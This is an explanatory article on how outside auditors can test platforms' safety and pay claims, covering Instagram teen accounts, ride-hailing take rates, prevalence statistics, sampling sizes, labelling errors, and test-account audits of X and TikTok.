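# Checking what platforms claim about safety and about who benefits: what outside audits can and cannot establish

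## What platforms claim and why outsiders cannot easily check it

Companies that run online platforms, including social networks, ride-hailing companies and AI developers, regularly make public claims about how their systems behave, what their safety measures achieve and who gets the money. An external audit tests such a claim, or the system behind it, and is carried out by people who do not work for the company. Researchers, journalists, campaign groups and commercial firms all do these audits, and they differ considerably in how much they can see and in who chose them.

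Platforms claim that teenagers' accounts are protected from harmful content and that drivers keep most of the fare. Instagram puts teenagers into a special type of account. On *Instagram Teen Accounts*, a page for parents, Instagram's owner Meta promises "built-in protections" that limit who can contact teenagers, what content they see and how much time they spend in the app. Lyft (2024), the American ride-hailing company, promised that drivers would always earn at least 70% of rider fares each week, "after external fees". Each of these promises combines several claims, and the evidence that would settle one often has no bearing on the others.

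### Five kinds of claim

The most modest claim a company can make is that a measure exists. According to Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally on Instagram* (2026), teenagers start in a "13+" content setting and need a parent's permission to choose a looser one. Anyone can check the default by opening an account with a teenager's birth date and looking at the menu. This check is easy but doesn't prove much, since a setting can appear in a menu without having any effect.

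A stronger claim is that the measure works as described. Meta also states that teenagers in a stricter setting, Limited Content, can't see or post comments. To check this, someone has to use the feature repeatedly, including in the ways a teenager trying to get around the restriction would. Even a hundred blocked attempts would only make the claim more plausible, whereas one comment that gets through would refute it. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, did this kind of work in March 2025 with test accounts, which researchers run to see what the platform shows a given kind of user. According to the campaign group Fairplay, the project covered 47 of the 53 teen safety tools listed on Meta's website and rated each red, yellow or green.

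Companies also make claims about how common harm is on their platforms. In April 2026 Meta asked parents in four countries to review Facebook posts that it had recommended to teenagers there, and fewer than 2% of the posts were considered inappropriate by most parents. Calculating a figure like this requires a definition of harm, counts of harmful items and of all items, and a sample that resembles what teenagers really see, and each choice affects the result. Under Meta's rule, a post that 45% of parents found inappropriate does not count as inappropriate. The figure is also a share of posts. Prevalence, the share of all views, messages or trips that involve a given harm, could be higher or lower, because one bad post may reach ten people or ten million. Even a low rate can mean regular exposure. If 2% held across a whole feed, a teenager who scrolled past 200 posts a day would see four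 inappropriate ones.

It is harder still to show that the measure caused a reduction. Meta asked Alice, a safety-testing firm formerly called ActiveFence, to assess the new settings, and Alice found 68% less mature content on default Teen Accounts than on a leading competitor's teen version. But the two apps have different users, videos and rules, and the gap may have existed before Meta introduced the setting in October 2025. Evidence of cause would come from comparing accounts that differ only in the setting. Alice's result for the stricter Limited Content setting, 96% less mature content than the competitor, allows something closer to that comparison. For every 100 mature items on the competitor's app, accounts in the default setting would have seen 32 and accounts in the stricter one 4. Both numbers come from the same app, so if Alice treated the two sets of accounts alike, the stricter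 setting probably does reduce mature content. The results don't show how much the default setting reduces it compared with no teen setting at all. Meta could find out by withholding the setting from a random sample of real teenagers, though whether it should is a separate question. Outsiders can't run that experiment because they don't control the setting.

The last kind of claim is that gains are divided in a stated way, and here most of the trouble is in the denominator. Suppose riders pay $1,000 and insurance, taxes and government charges take $250. Lyft's 2024 promise guaranteed the driver 70% of the remaining $750, which is $525, or a little over half of what riders paid. Had external fees passed about 29% of the total, Lyft could have kept its promise while drivers received less than half. In May 2026 the company replaced this commitment. Lyft's *An update for drivers* (2026) caps the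 company's own fee at 30% of everything passengers pay in a month, and puts the average fee at around 14%. On the same $1,000 the cap would let Lyft keep $300, leaving the driver $450. (Lyft also moved card-processing charges out of external fees and into its own fee, which narrows the difference somewhat.)

A platform's take rate is the share of the customer's payment that it keeps, and estimates of it vary widely. NELP's *Unpacking Uber and Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025), a report from an American labour advocacy group, reproduces Uber pay statements that attribute 17% of the fares to Uber, 45% to the driver and the remaining 38% to neither. Excluding the 38% raises the driver's share to 73%, so the same statements support both "drivers keep most of the fare" and "drivers get less than half". Consumer Reports (2026), an American product-testing organisation, calculated that Uber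 and Lyft keep between 43% and 49.5% of each fare, about three times the average that Lyft gives for itself. Much of the gap could come from how each side counts insurance and taxes; Uber, for example, lists commercial insurance separately from the amount it keeps. Resolving the difference would require the payments, payouts and outside bills for all trips. According to a companion NELP factsheet, only the two companies have pay data for all of their drivers, and they have consistently refused to release it.

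### Why the systems are hard to see into

Secrecy is the obvious obstacle to checking platforms' claims, though governments have sometimes forced disclosure. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines ran and that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Staff at American arranged the search results to favour the company's own flights, and its president told Congress that it had built the system for this purpose. In 1984 US regulators ordered the operators of such systems to disclose their sorting criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. Platforms today treat the equivalent information as a trade secret, partly out of self-interest and partly because spammers could exploit it. Reddit published its code but withheld the part that protects its voting from bots.

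Even when a platform publishes its code, it can leave out the important parts. The social network X released much of the code behind its feed in 2023 and again in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, traced the code backwards from the user's feed and found 13 points where the running code depends on a model, list or setting that X did not release. The missing values include the 30 weights that determine how much a predicted like, reply or repost adds to a post's score, all of which X's public code sets to zero.

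Even if every company published everything, platforms would still be hard to check because they are so complex. X's release is roughly 615,000 lines long. Sandvig and colleagues remark that nobody should expect to find a line in which the program checks a user's race and then discriminates. Expert programmers have publicly disagreed about what one published piece of Reddit's ranking code does, and some resorted to feeding it data and observing the output.

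Personalisation makes a platform's output depend on the user's data as well as the code, so a harmful pattern may appear only for certain people, and nobody can see it from a single account. For one ride in Kansas City, requested at the same time, Consumer Reports collected 29 different prices from 55 potential customers. These differences could mean that Uber and Lyft charge according to who is asking, but Uber objected that the volunteers' screenshots record the time only to the minute, while its prices can update within seconds. The objection is fair, because personalised prices and constantly changing prices look alike from outside, and the exact request times that would help to tell them apart are in the company's systems.

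Platforms change their rules as well as their prices. In 2022 Uber moved driver pay in many cities to a new algorithm, and The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) could not establish all the factors the algorithm used. After Alice's testers came across videos of "car surfing" on Instagram, Meta found that its policies covered subway surfing but not car surfing, and rewrote them. The change was welcome, but such changes mean that an audit describes a system as it stood during the test.

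Language models have recently made these systems harder to check. X has added its own model, Grok, to the system that ranks and moderates posts. Bekavac and Mayer report that when the feature is on, Grok attaches 13 labels and scores to every post, and four filters remove posts that it marks as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The public code includes the filters but not the instructions to Grok or any definition of "spam" or "low quality". An older classifier would give the same post the same answer every time, but a language model may not, so an auditor who repeats a test can get a different result even when nothing has changed. The code also has the Grok layer switched off by default and omits the live setting, so outsiders cannot use it to confirm that the layer is running. Mark Zuckerberg has told investors that Meta is also merging language models with the recommendation systems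 behind Facebook and Instagram.

### What an auditor can see

How much an auditor can check depends on their access to the system. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies them to AI models. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, as anyone with an account can. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling an input), and can retrain the model to look for hidden behavior. Grey-box access covers the cases in between.

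Outside-the-box access, a term that Casper and colleagues introduced, means that the auditor sees the code, documents, training data, logs and internal test results that surround the model. Source code counts as "outside" because, in a system built on machine learning, it mostly sets out how to train and run the model, while what the model learned is in the weights. X's release gave the public a good deal of outside-the-box access but no white-box access to the model that scores posts. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box and outside-the-box access allow far more scrutiny than black-box access alone.

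The form of access an auditor needs depends on the claim. A test account is enough to confirm that a setting exists or to find a case where it fails. Logs and ledgers record the level of harm across all teenagers and how all fares are divided, and an auditor could not learn either from a model's weights.

### The main methods

Sandvig and colleagues took the word "audit" from field experiments of the 1970s, in which American government economists measured racial discrimination in housing. A later version of the method sends employers matched CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. They proposed five designs for doing something similar to algorithms. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 published audits with a slightly different list of five. Put together, the two lists give six methods:

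- Code audit: researchers obtain the code and analyse it.
- Noninvasive user audit: ordinary users answer questions about what the platform showed them, or share their own records of it.
- Scraping audit: researchers send the platform repeated queries and save the results, without posing as users.
- Sock puppet audit: computer programs pose as users, through test accounts.
- Carrier puppet audit: the programs again pose as users, but their actions affect the live system and may carry over to real people.
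- Crowdsourced audit: researchers recruit real people to carry out set tasks, as Consumer Reports did with its volunteers.

All these methods except the code audit rely on the platform's output. They differ in what they can show about cause. In a sock puppet or crowdsourced audit, the researcher controls how the accounts differ. User surveys and scraping lack that control, and Sandvig and colleagues warn that worse results for one group of users could therefore have many explanations.

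### Who does the checking

An auditor can work inside the company, be hired or invited by it, or be independent of it. All three kinds have examined Instagram's teen settings. Meta's survey of parents is an internal audit. No one is better placed to audit the settings than Meta, which has the logs and can run experiments on real users, but Meta also decides which results to publish.

Meta chose Alice as the invited auditor and announced the findings, and Alice's *Evaluation of Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026) calls the work part of "a collaborative effort with Meta". One benefit was that Meta adjusted its detection after Alice found accounts that had slipped past the safeguards, and Alice tested again before publication. But the arrangement also meant that Alice judged what was "mature" by Meta's guidelines, so a reader who thinks those guidelines are too loose will learn little from the 68%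 figure. Auditors run a related risk when they rely on a company's account of its own system, which may be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of TikTok in which the app gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

The three positions are usually labelled first-party, second-party and third-party, though the last two are easy to confuse. Solarova and colleagues reserve "third-party" for independent certification bodies and public authorities, and count business partners and customers as second-party. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets safety and audit duties for online platforms, requires the largest platforms to undergo a yearly audit by an independent firm that they pay.

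Béjar ran his tests independently of Meta. He could choose his own questions and publish without the company's approval, but he had only black-box access. Independence from the company does not guarantee neutrality. Fairplay campaigns for the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill before the US Congress, and presents the results as grounds for passing it. A sceptical reader can still ask whether anyone else got the same results. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group based at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with Béjar to verify them in June and July 2025.

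## Turning a claim into something that can be measured

The claim "Instagram protects teenagers from violent content" is too vague to test. A tester first has to specify the population (which teenagers, and whether they include those who signed up with an adult's birth date), the unit (posts, views or people), the denominator, the period, and the comparison (what the result is supposed to be better than). Public claims often leave at least one of these unspecified, and the tester's choice can change the answer.

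Suppose 1,000 teenagers each scroll past 100 posts a day for a week, which makes 700,000 views. Of those views, 350 are of violent posts, all seen by the same 70 teenagers. The company could truthfully say that 99.95% of what teenagers saw was free of violence, and a campaign group could truthfully say that 7% of teenagers saw violent posts that week. Over a month, violent posts might well stay at 0.05% of views, but the share of teenagers who have seen at least one can rise and cannot fall.

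### Prevalence as the platforms define it

The big social platforms mostly measure safety by counting views. Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) presents prevalence as the best answer to the question "How safe is the platform?" According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company samples views from across Facebook or Instagram, has reviewers label whether the content breaks the rules, and divides the estimated number of violating views by the estimated number of all views. For violent and graphic content on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a prevalence of 0.20% to 0.21%, or about 20 in every 10,000 views. This range is a 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for random sampling error.

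Unlike most safety claims, this number is properly specified, but it doesn't measure the safety of the whole platform. The sample comes from the parts of the apps that account for more than 90% of views and excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, so it can't help check a claim about strangers contacting teenagers.

It also ignores severity. Meta assumes that impact is proportional to the number of views, so a view of a killing counts the same as a view of the mildest injury that breaks the rules. The measure also doesn't distinguish 70 teenagers who each see five violent posts from 350 who each see one. Meta could make that distinction, because its *Widely Viewed Content Report* counts viewers as well as views. In that report, someone who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but one viewer.

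A platform's figures also miss harm that the wording of its policy doesn't cover. The bullying figure in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes only cases that a reviewer can recognise without deeper knowledge of the context. A photo whose cruelty only classmates would understand is not counted, and a good deal of bullying between teenagers is probably like that.

Prevalence counts rule-breaking, so it changes when the rules change. YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, which Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* defines as the share of views that go to content breaking the site's guidelines, excluding spam. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, the rate rose slightly because YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025. If a company dropped a rule, its prevalence would fall even if users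 kept seeing the same content.

The denominator can change too. YouTube (2026) announced that from 24 August it would count a view from the first frame, including for videos that autoplay on the home page. Suppose the old definition gave 10,000 views, 18 of them violating, and the new one adds 5,000 brief views, 3 of them violating. The rate drops from 0.18% to 0.14%, even though users saw the same videos. YouTube did not say whether it would use the new definition for its violative view rate, so anyone comparing the rate before and after that date needs to find out.

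Comparisons between companies can therefore mislead. Snap, which runs Snapchat, reports a violative view rate of about 0.01% for the second half of 2025. Facebook's figure for violent content alone is twenty times that, but Snap applies its own rules to views of Snaps and Stories, and the two companies' reviewers may not agree on what counts as a violation. Outsiders can address this by applying a single definition to every platform, as Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) did for misinformation on six platforms in four EU countries, using about 3.3 million posts from October 2025. Those posts were all about five topics, such as health and migration, so the results can rank the platforms on those topics but can't be compared with Meta's figures, which are shares of all views.

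### How many views an auditor needs

An audit that finds no harm only puts an upper limit on how common the harm could be. If an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen views and finds no harm, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean views, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of 3,000 clean views is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. Ruling out a rate of 5 in 10,000 takes 6,000 clean views. The same rule applies to safety features. If a feature blocks all 100 attempts to post a comment, it could still fail 3% of the time.

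Measuring a rate takes far more. Say the true prevalence is 5 in 10,000 and the auditor wants to be within 20% of it, so between 4 and 6, with 95% confidence. The standard formula is

*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (0.2² × *p*)

and with *p* = 0.0005 it gives about 192,000 views. What drives the number up is the rarity of the harm. Those 192,000 views contain only about 96 harmful ones, and a count of 96 varies by chance by around 20 either way.

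Detecting a change is harder again. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 5 to 4 in 10,000, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

which comes to about 706,000 views in each period. That is a 20% reduction in harm, which any safety team would be glad to announce, and an outsider with a few thousand screenshots has almost no chance of seeing it.

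Even these figures are optimistic for outside auditors, because they hold only if every view is an independent draw. An auditor who recruits volunteers gets many views from each person, and those views resemble each other. With 100 views per volunteer, a correlation of just 0.01 between any two views by the same person nearly doubles the number of views needed, from 706,000 to about 1.4 million.

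Platforms can get a precise estimate from fewer views by sampling more heavily where they expect violations, which outsiders mostly can't do. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid an MIT statistician to write, describes a classifier that scores videos for risk and a sample that over-represents the risky ones. In Barnett's worked example, the riskiest 1% of views gets 6.4% of a daily sample of 4,000, while the safest 80% gets only about half. YouTube then weights each group's rate by its true share of all views, so oversampling risky videos doesn't inflate the overall rate. By the ordinary sampling formula, the 4,000 views in the example give about the same precision as 6,800 chosen purely at random.

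Over a quarter, the method gave YouTube a rate of 0.18% for early 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to follow large trends, though not to tell 0.17% in one quarter from 0.18% in the next. (Barnett's own conclusion puts the rate at "about 0.01%", which is the margin of error. The figure in the review's table is eighteen times higher.)

Sampling can matter more to an audit than access to a system's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained automated auditors to estimate the gap between an AI classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. When the auditing model was reasonably large, increasing the number of queries within a range of 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap can be estimated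 from the classifier's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. An outsider trying to measure prevalence lacks a random sample of what real users see.

### When the labels are wrong

The arithmetic so far has assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.05%, and a reviewer catches every violation but wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts. In a sample of 10,000 views, the reviewer would flag the 5 violations plus about 100 of the 9,995 harmless posts. The reported prevalence would be about 1.05%, roughly 20 times the true figure. If the platform then halved the true prevalence, the reported figure would fall only to about 1.02%.

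An auditor can correct for false positives by subtracting their rate, but must know that rate very precisely. If it could be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.1%, the corrected estimate is uncertain by 0.1 percentage points either way, which is twice the prevalence. A larger sample doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the number of false positives grows in proportion to the sample.

Meta sometimes has two reviewers label an item and a third break ties. If their mistakes were independent, this would reduce a 1% false-positive rate to about 0.03%, and the auditor in the example would report 8 in 10,000 when the true figure is 5. But reviewers who learned from the same guidelines are likely to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

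Meta's own figures show how much labelling matters. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement and stated that views of such content had not really increased. The figure rose again the next quarter, and *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed the rise largely to new training for reviewers. In the fourth quarter it rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) again cited reviewer training. These explanations may all be correct. Meta could demonstrate this by having the newly trained reviewers relabel a sample from before the training, but outsiders cannot check because they have neither the samples nor the labels.

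Outside reviewers have tended not to check how accurately platforms label content. Barnett judged labelling errors at YouTube unlikely to be common, based on the company's procedures for training and checking its own reviewers. He did not assess the quality of those reviewers' decisions and had no access to the underlying data or code. If the reported rate is 0.18%, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would account for more than half of it.

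Language models now do some of the labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that draws a risk-weighted sample of views every day and has a language model label it, with a set of trusted labels as a check. This makes daily measurement affordable. Meta announced in March 2026 that its next reports would also reflect AI measurement of prevalence. But if a company uses similar models to remove posts and to measure what the removal missed, both may overlook the same kind of harm, which would then stay on the platform without being counted.

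A company under pressure could also exploit its labeller's mistakes. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a platform that has to keep its average harm score below a published limit. Each harmful item came in two versions with the same meaning, for instance with different captions, and the labeller scored one version high and the other low. With the limit at 0.10, the platform could meet it and make the most profit by recommending only harmful items, all in their low-scoring versions. When Burnat and Davidson gave both versions the higher of the two scores, harmful recommendations fell to zero at the same limit. This is a reason to distrust a safety score that improves soon after a regulator starts using it, although the simulation is not evidence that any real platform exploits its labeller this way.

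### Averages of shares

Claims about money need the same care with units. Suppose a ride-hailing platform handles two trips, keeping £2 of a £10 fare (20%) and £16 of a £40 fare (40%). Its average take rate per trip is 30%, but it has kept £18 of the £50 in total fares, which is 36%.

Both figures are correct. A driver who averaged the platform's percentage across trips would get 30%, which counts a short trip as much as an airport run. The 36% counts every pound equally, so it better shows how passengers' money is divided between the platform and its drivers. If the platform had promised to keep no more than 30%, it would have met that promise on the per-trip average but not on the total. Lyft's current cap applies to everything passengers pay in a month, so the total is the right figure for checking it.

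The per-trip average can be higher or lower than the platform's share of the money. Had the platform kept £4 of the £10 fare and £8 of the £40 fare, the per-trip average would still be 30%, but its share of the money would be 24%. Without knowing whether the platform takes a larger percentage of expensive trips or cheap ones, a reader who has only the per-trip average can't tell whether the platform's share of the money is above or below it. The choice of average also affects how to interpret Uber's take rates, which researchers have measured from drivers' pooled records.

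A platform's overall share of fares can change even when every price stays the same. With two £10 trips for each £40 trip, the platform in the first example keeps £20 of £60, or 33%. If the mix shifts to two £40 trips for each £10 trip, it keeps £34 of £90, or 38%. A critic might call that an increase in the platform's cut, and the platform could reply that it hasn't raised its cut on any kind of trip. Settling the argument requires comparing the platform's cut on similar trips.

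### What would have happened otherwise

Even a perfectly measured fall in harm does not show that a safety measure caused it. The claim "our measure reduced harm" is a comparison between what happened and what would have happened to the same people, at the same time, without the measure. Researchers call the second situation the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to find a substitute for it.

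The previous quarter is the usual baseline, but it is a poor one. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook has roughly tripled since the end of 2024. The two earliest figures below come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, and the later ones come from Meta's reports.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
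|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and workflow |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | "Real world events" |

Each explanation is a plausible causal claim, but Meta showed no comparison to support it. In the same report in which it attributed the latest rise to real-world events, Meta credited its language models with a fall in the rate of nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. But if outside events can raise one rate by a third in half a year, something other than Meta's models could have lowered another by a similar proportion. The fall also appeared in the first report after Meta's announcement about AI measurement, so a change of labeller may have contributed.

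Critics of the platforms make the same leap. A watchdog counted abusive Facebook comments aimed at American lawmakers before and after Meta relaxed its moderation in 2025. Threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, and the watchdog blamed Meta's decision to scale back proactive enforcement. The increase is large and the policy may well be to blame, but lawmakers may also have received more comments of every kind, or angrier ones, in a tense political year. The count can't separate these possibilities because it has no denominator, a weakness it shares with the incident counts that AI companies disclose.

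The best estimate of what would have happened without a safety measure comes from an experiment that outsiders can't run. The platform withholds the measure from a random group of users and gives it to the rest. Both groups experience the same news and the same changes to the rest of the app, and the same reviewers can label posts from both without knowing which group each post came from. The measure then accounts for any difference beyond chance. If it seems wrong to withhold protection from teenagers, the company can introduce the measure in stages and choose at random who gets it first.

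Experiments are less accurate when users affect each other. If a feature discourages some teenagers from sending abuse, their friends in the group without it also benefit, so the experiment understates the effect. Assigning whole schools or regions to one group or the other reduces this problem but requires many more users.

Outsiders can look for accidental experiments instead. Suppose a platform introduces a measure in one country and prevalence there falls from 5 to 4 in 10,000, while in a similar country without the measure it falls from 5 to 4.5. The measure accounts for a drop of about 0.5 in 10,000, provided prevalence would otherwise have fallen equally in both countries. This comparison requires separate figures for each country, but Meta designs its published prevalence as a global estimate.

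Platforms don't always use their own data this way, or at least don't publish the results. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the risk assessments that Snap and YouTube filed under the DSA with internal documents from American lawsuits. Both companies list safety tools as protections without disclosing how many people use them or what difference they make, although they have the data to work this out. Internal YouTube messages suggest that the company never evaluated whether its screen-time reminders help people manage their use. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that internal teams at TikTok expected time-management tools to do little about harmful use by minors. Neither TikTok's risk assessment nor the outside audit of it considered whether the tools work.

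Low adoption can sometimes be enough to show that a safety tool has little effect across a platform. Plaintiffs suing Snap say that under 0.33% of its teenage users are enrolled in Family Center, its main parental-control tool. (The exhibit behind that figure is sealed, and the filing gives no date for it.) Even if Family Center protected every enrolled teenager completely, harm across the platform would fall by only about a third of one per cent, unless those teenagers had been exposed to far more of it than average. Detecting a fall that small from a starting rate of 5 in 10,000 views would require nearly three billion labelled views in each period. Comparing enrolled teenagers with the rest would require far fewer, but parents who enrol probably also supervise their children more closely in other ways, so the tool's measured effect would include the effect of that supervision.

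Burnat and Davidson point out that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has proposed that platforms collect safety metrics while testing changes to their recommender systems. Companies commonly run such tests by giving the new version to a random group of users, mainly to see how it affects engagement. Adding a measure of harm would produce the missing comparison with little extra work, though the company would still control who saw the result.

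## Testing a platform from outside with test accounts and field experiments

Outsiders can run small experiments without the company's help, though they can't withhold a safety measure from a random half of a platform's users. They can open test accounts and vary what the platform knows about them, or recruit real users and change their feeds before the posts reach the screen.

### How a test-account audit works

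The researcher first decides which users to imitate and what should differ between them. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) audited X in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They wrote 14 personas that combined American census data with political types from the Pew Research Center. They ran 80 accounts for each, 1,120 in total, and randomly gave each account either a baseline profile or one with a different age, gender or location.

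The accounts then need something to do. Most earlier audits used fixed scripts, such as watching every video on a chosen topic and skipping the rest. Morosini and colleagues had a language model read each post and decide, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. All 80 accounts of a persona followed the same instructions, because a feed responds to behaviour as well as to the profile. If the account with the older birth date also liked different posts, nobody could tell which of the two had changed its feed. The quantity to estimate is

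Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π]

where *Y* is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, *s*₁ and *s*₀ are two versions of the profile, and π is the behaviour, which stays the same.

The researcher records what the accounts see, labels it and compares the groups. In the 24 days from election day in November 2024, the accounts on X viewed posts more than 200,000 times. The For You feed, which X's algorithm ranks, contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning material than the chronological Following feed. Changing the age, gender or location made almost no difference on average, but it did change the feed for some personas. There were about twice as many statistically significant effects on individual personas as chance would produce, so roughly half of them may be flukes. This is decent evidence that X responds to demographics for some kinds of user, but only weak evidence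 of which kinds.

An audit must also measure noise, since two accounts that do exactly the same thing still see different posts. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran identical pairs of accounts to measure how much their feeds differed by chance. Only a difference larger than that counts as a response to the user.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

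The DSA bans platforms from showing minors advertising based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) tests whether TikTok complies.

They set up pairs of accounts, one registered as a 16- or 17-year-old and the other as a 20- or 21-year-old. The two accounts in a pair had the same gender and the same interest, connected through Germany and ran at the same time. TikTok could tell their ages only from the birth dates given at registration. For a day, each account searched for its topic and watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos, until it had watched 25 or considered 51. Then, for ten days in December 2025, it scrolled through the For You feed for an hour a day, engaging with matching videos and skipping the others.

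An AI model sorted the ads into three types using three frames from each video. Formal ads are those that advertisers pay TikTok to show, and TikTok labels them. Disclosed ads are promotions by creators or brands who don't pay TikTok but use its disclosure label. Undisclosed ads are the same kind of promotion without the label. Two of the researchers classified 113 videos by hand, and each researcher's classifications matched the model's for roughly nine in ten. They drew the sample from each of the model's categories, so the check directly tests whether the videos flagged as ads were ads.

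The researchers dropped a fourth pair of accounts, focused on politics, because its feeds filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani political disputes that the model often mislabelled. That left six accounts, 7,095 videos and 1,346 ads. The table combines disclosed and undisclosed ads under "creator and brand promotion".

| Account | Formal ads | Matching its interest | Creator and brand promotion | Matching its interest |
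|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, age 16 | 21 | 1 | 148 | 136 |
| Fitness, age 17 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 40 |
| Gaming, age 16 | 7 | 3 | 44 | 41 |
| Beauty, age 21 | 6 | 2 | 240 | 154 |
| Fitness, age 20 | 301 | 58 | 233 | 214 |
| Gaming, age 21 | 208 | 49 | 93 | 82 |

Some beauty ads would reach any teenager, so the researchers took the share of ads about beauty shown to the teenage account interested in beauty and subtracted the share shown to the teenage accounts with other interests. For creator and brand promotion, these shares were 92% and 6%. The researchers call the difference of 86 percentage points the profiling effect. It ranged from 84 to 93 points across the three teenage accounts, but only from 10 to 16 points for formal ads shown to adults, where profiling is legal.

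Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok's formal advertising complies with the ban, but the evidence is thin because the three teenage accounts saw only 28 formal ads in total. The gaming teenager's formal ads look profiled, since 3 of 7 were about gaming, compared with 2 of 21 for the other teenagers. The researchers mark this gap as statistically significant in their table but set it aside in their text because the numbers are so small. An exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08, so setting it aside was reasonable. But 28 ads are too few to rule profiling out. TikTok did show the teenagers far fewer formal ads overall (28, against 515 for the adults), although in the beauty pair the teenager saw more than the adult.

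The result for creator and brand promotion is much more solid, but it has two possible explanations. TikTok might single out promotional videos and match them to teenagers' interests, or it might recommend them as it recommends everything else. The accounts liked and bookmarked every video on their topic, so their feeds probably filled up with that topic, promotional or not. If 90% of the ordinary videos in the beauty teenager's feed were also about beauty, the promotional videos would match the teenager's interests no more closely than the rest. The published data don't give the topics of the ordinary videos, so readers can't check this. The adults' figures, at 60 to 87 points for the same kind of content, fit the second explanation fairly well.

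Whether any of this breaks the law depends on what counts as an advertisement. The DSA's definition covers only content that a platform is paid to promote. Under that definition, the three teenage TikTok accounts saw 28 ads, of which 4 matched their interests. A 2006 EU directive defines advertising by its commercial purpose. Under that definition, the same feeds contained 265 ads, of which 221 matched.

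The labelling rule works similarly. Platforms must give creators a tool for declaring promotional content, and TikTok provides one. Creators had used it on 14 of the 237 promotional videos that the teenage accounts saw, but under the DSA the creators, not TikTok, are responsible for the missing labels. Solarova and colleagues want the law to define advertising by purpose, extend the profiling ban to match, and make platforms find and label undisclosed ads themselves. They note that their own small model could recognise most undisclosed ads from three frames.

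Passing a test of the advertising rule doesn't show that a platform complies with all of Article 28, the part of the DSA that protects minors. *Protection of minors on social media platforms* (2026), a study by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), concludes that TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube all violate Article 28.

### Instagram's teen safety tools

Béjar's test of Instagram checked a more basic claim, that each safety tool does what Meta announced. According to Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), the testers created accounts for teenagers, for supervising parents and for people trying to reach or harass a teenager. They used each tool normally, then tried to get around it, and recorded the screen. They rated a tool red if it no longer existed or they could defeat it in under three minutes. Yellow meant it worked but had serious limitations,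 such as users having to find it and switch it on. Green meant it worked as described.

Of the 47 tools, 30 were rated red, 9 yellow and 8 green. One teenage test account sent another an abusive message, and Instagram delivered it without a warning. In March 2025 an adult account could message a teenager who didn't follow it, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed this later.

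The testers worked from Meta's own web page of safety tools, which is really a list of announcements, and nine of the 30 tools they rated red seem to have been discontinued. So 64% is the share of Meta's announced protections that failed, and the share of active tools that fail would be lower. But the page didn't tell parents which tools had been discontinued.

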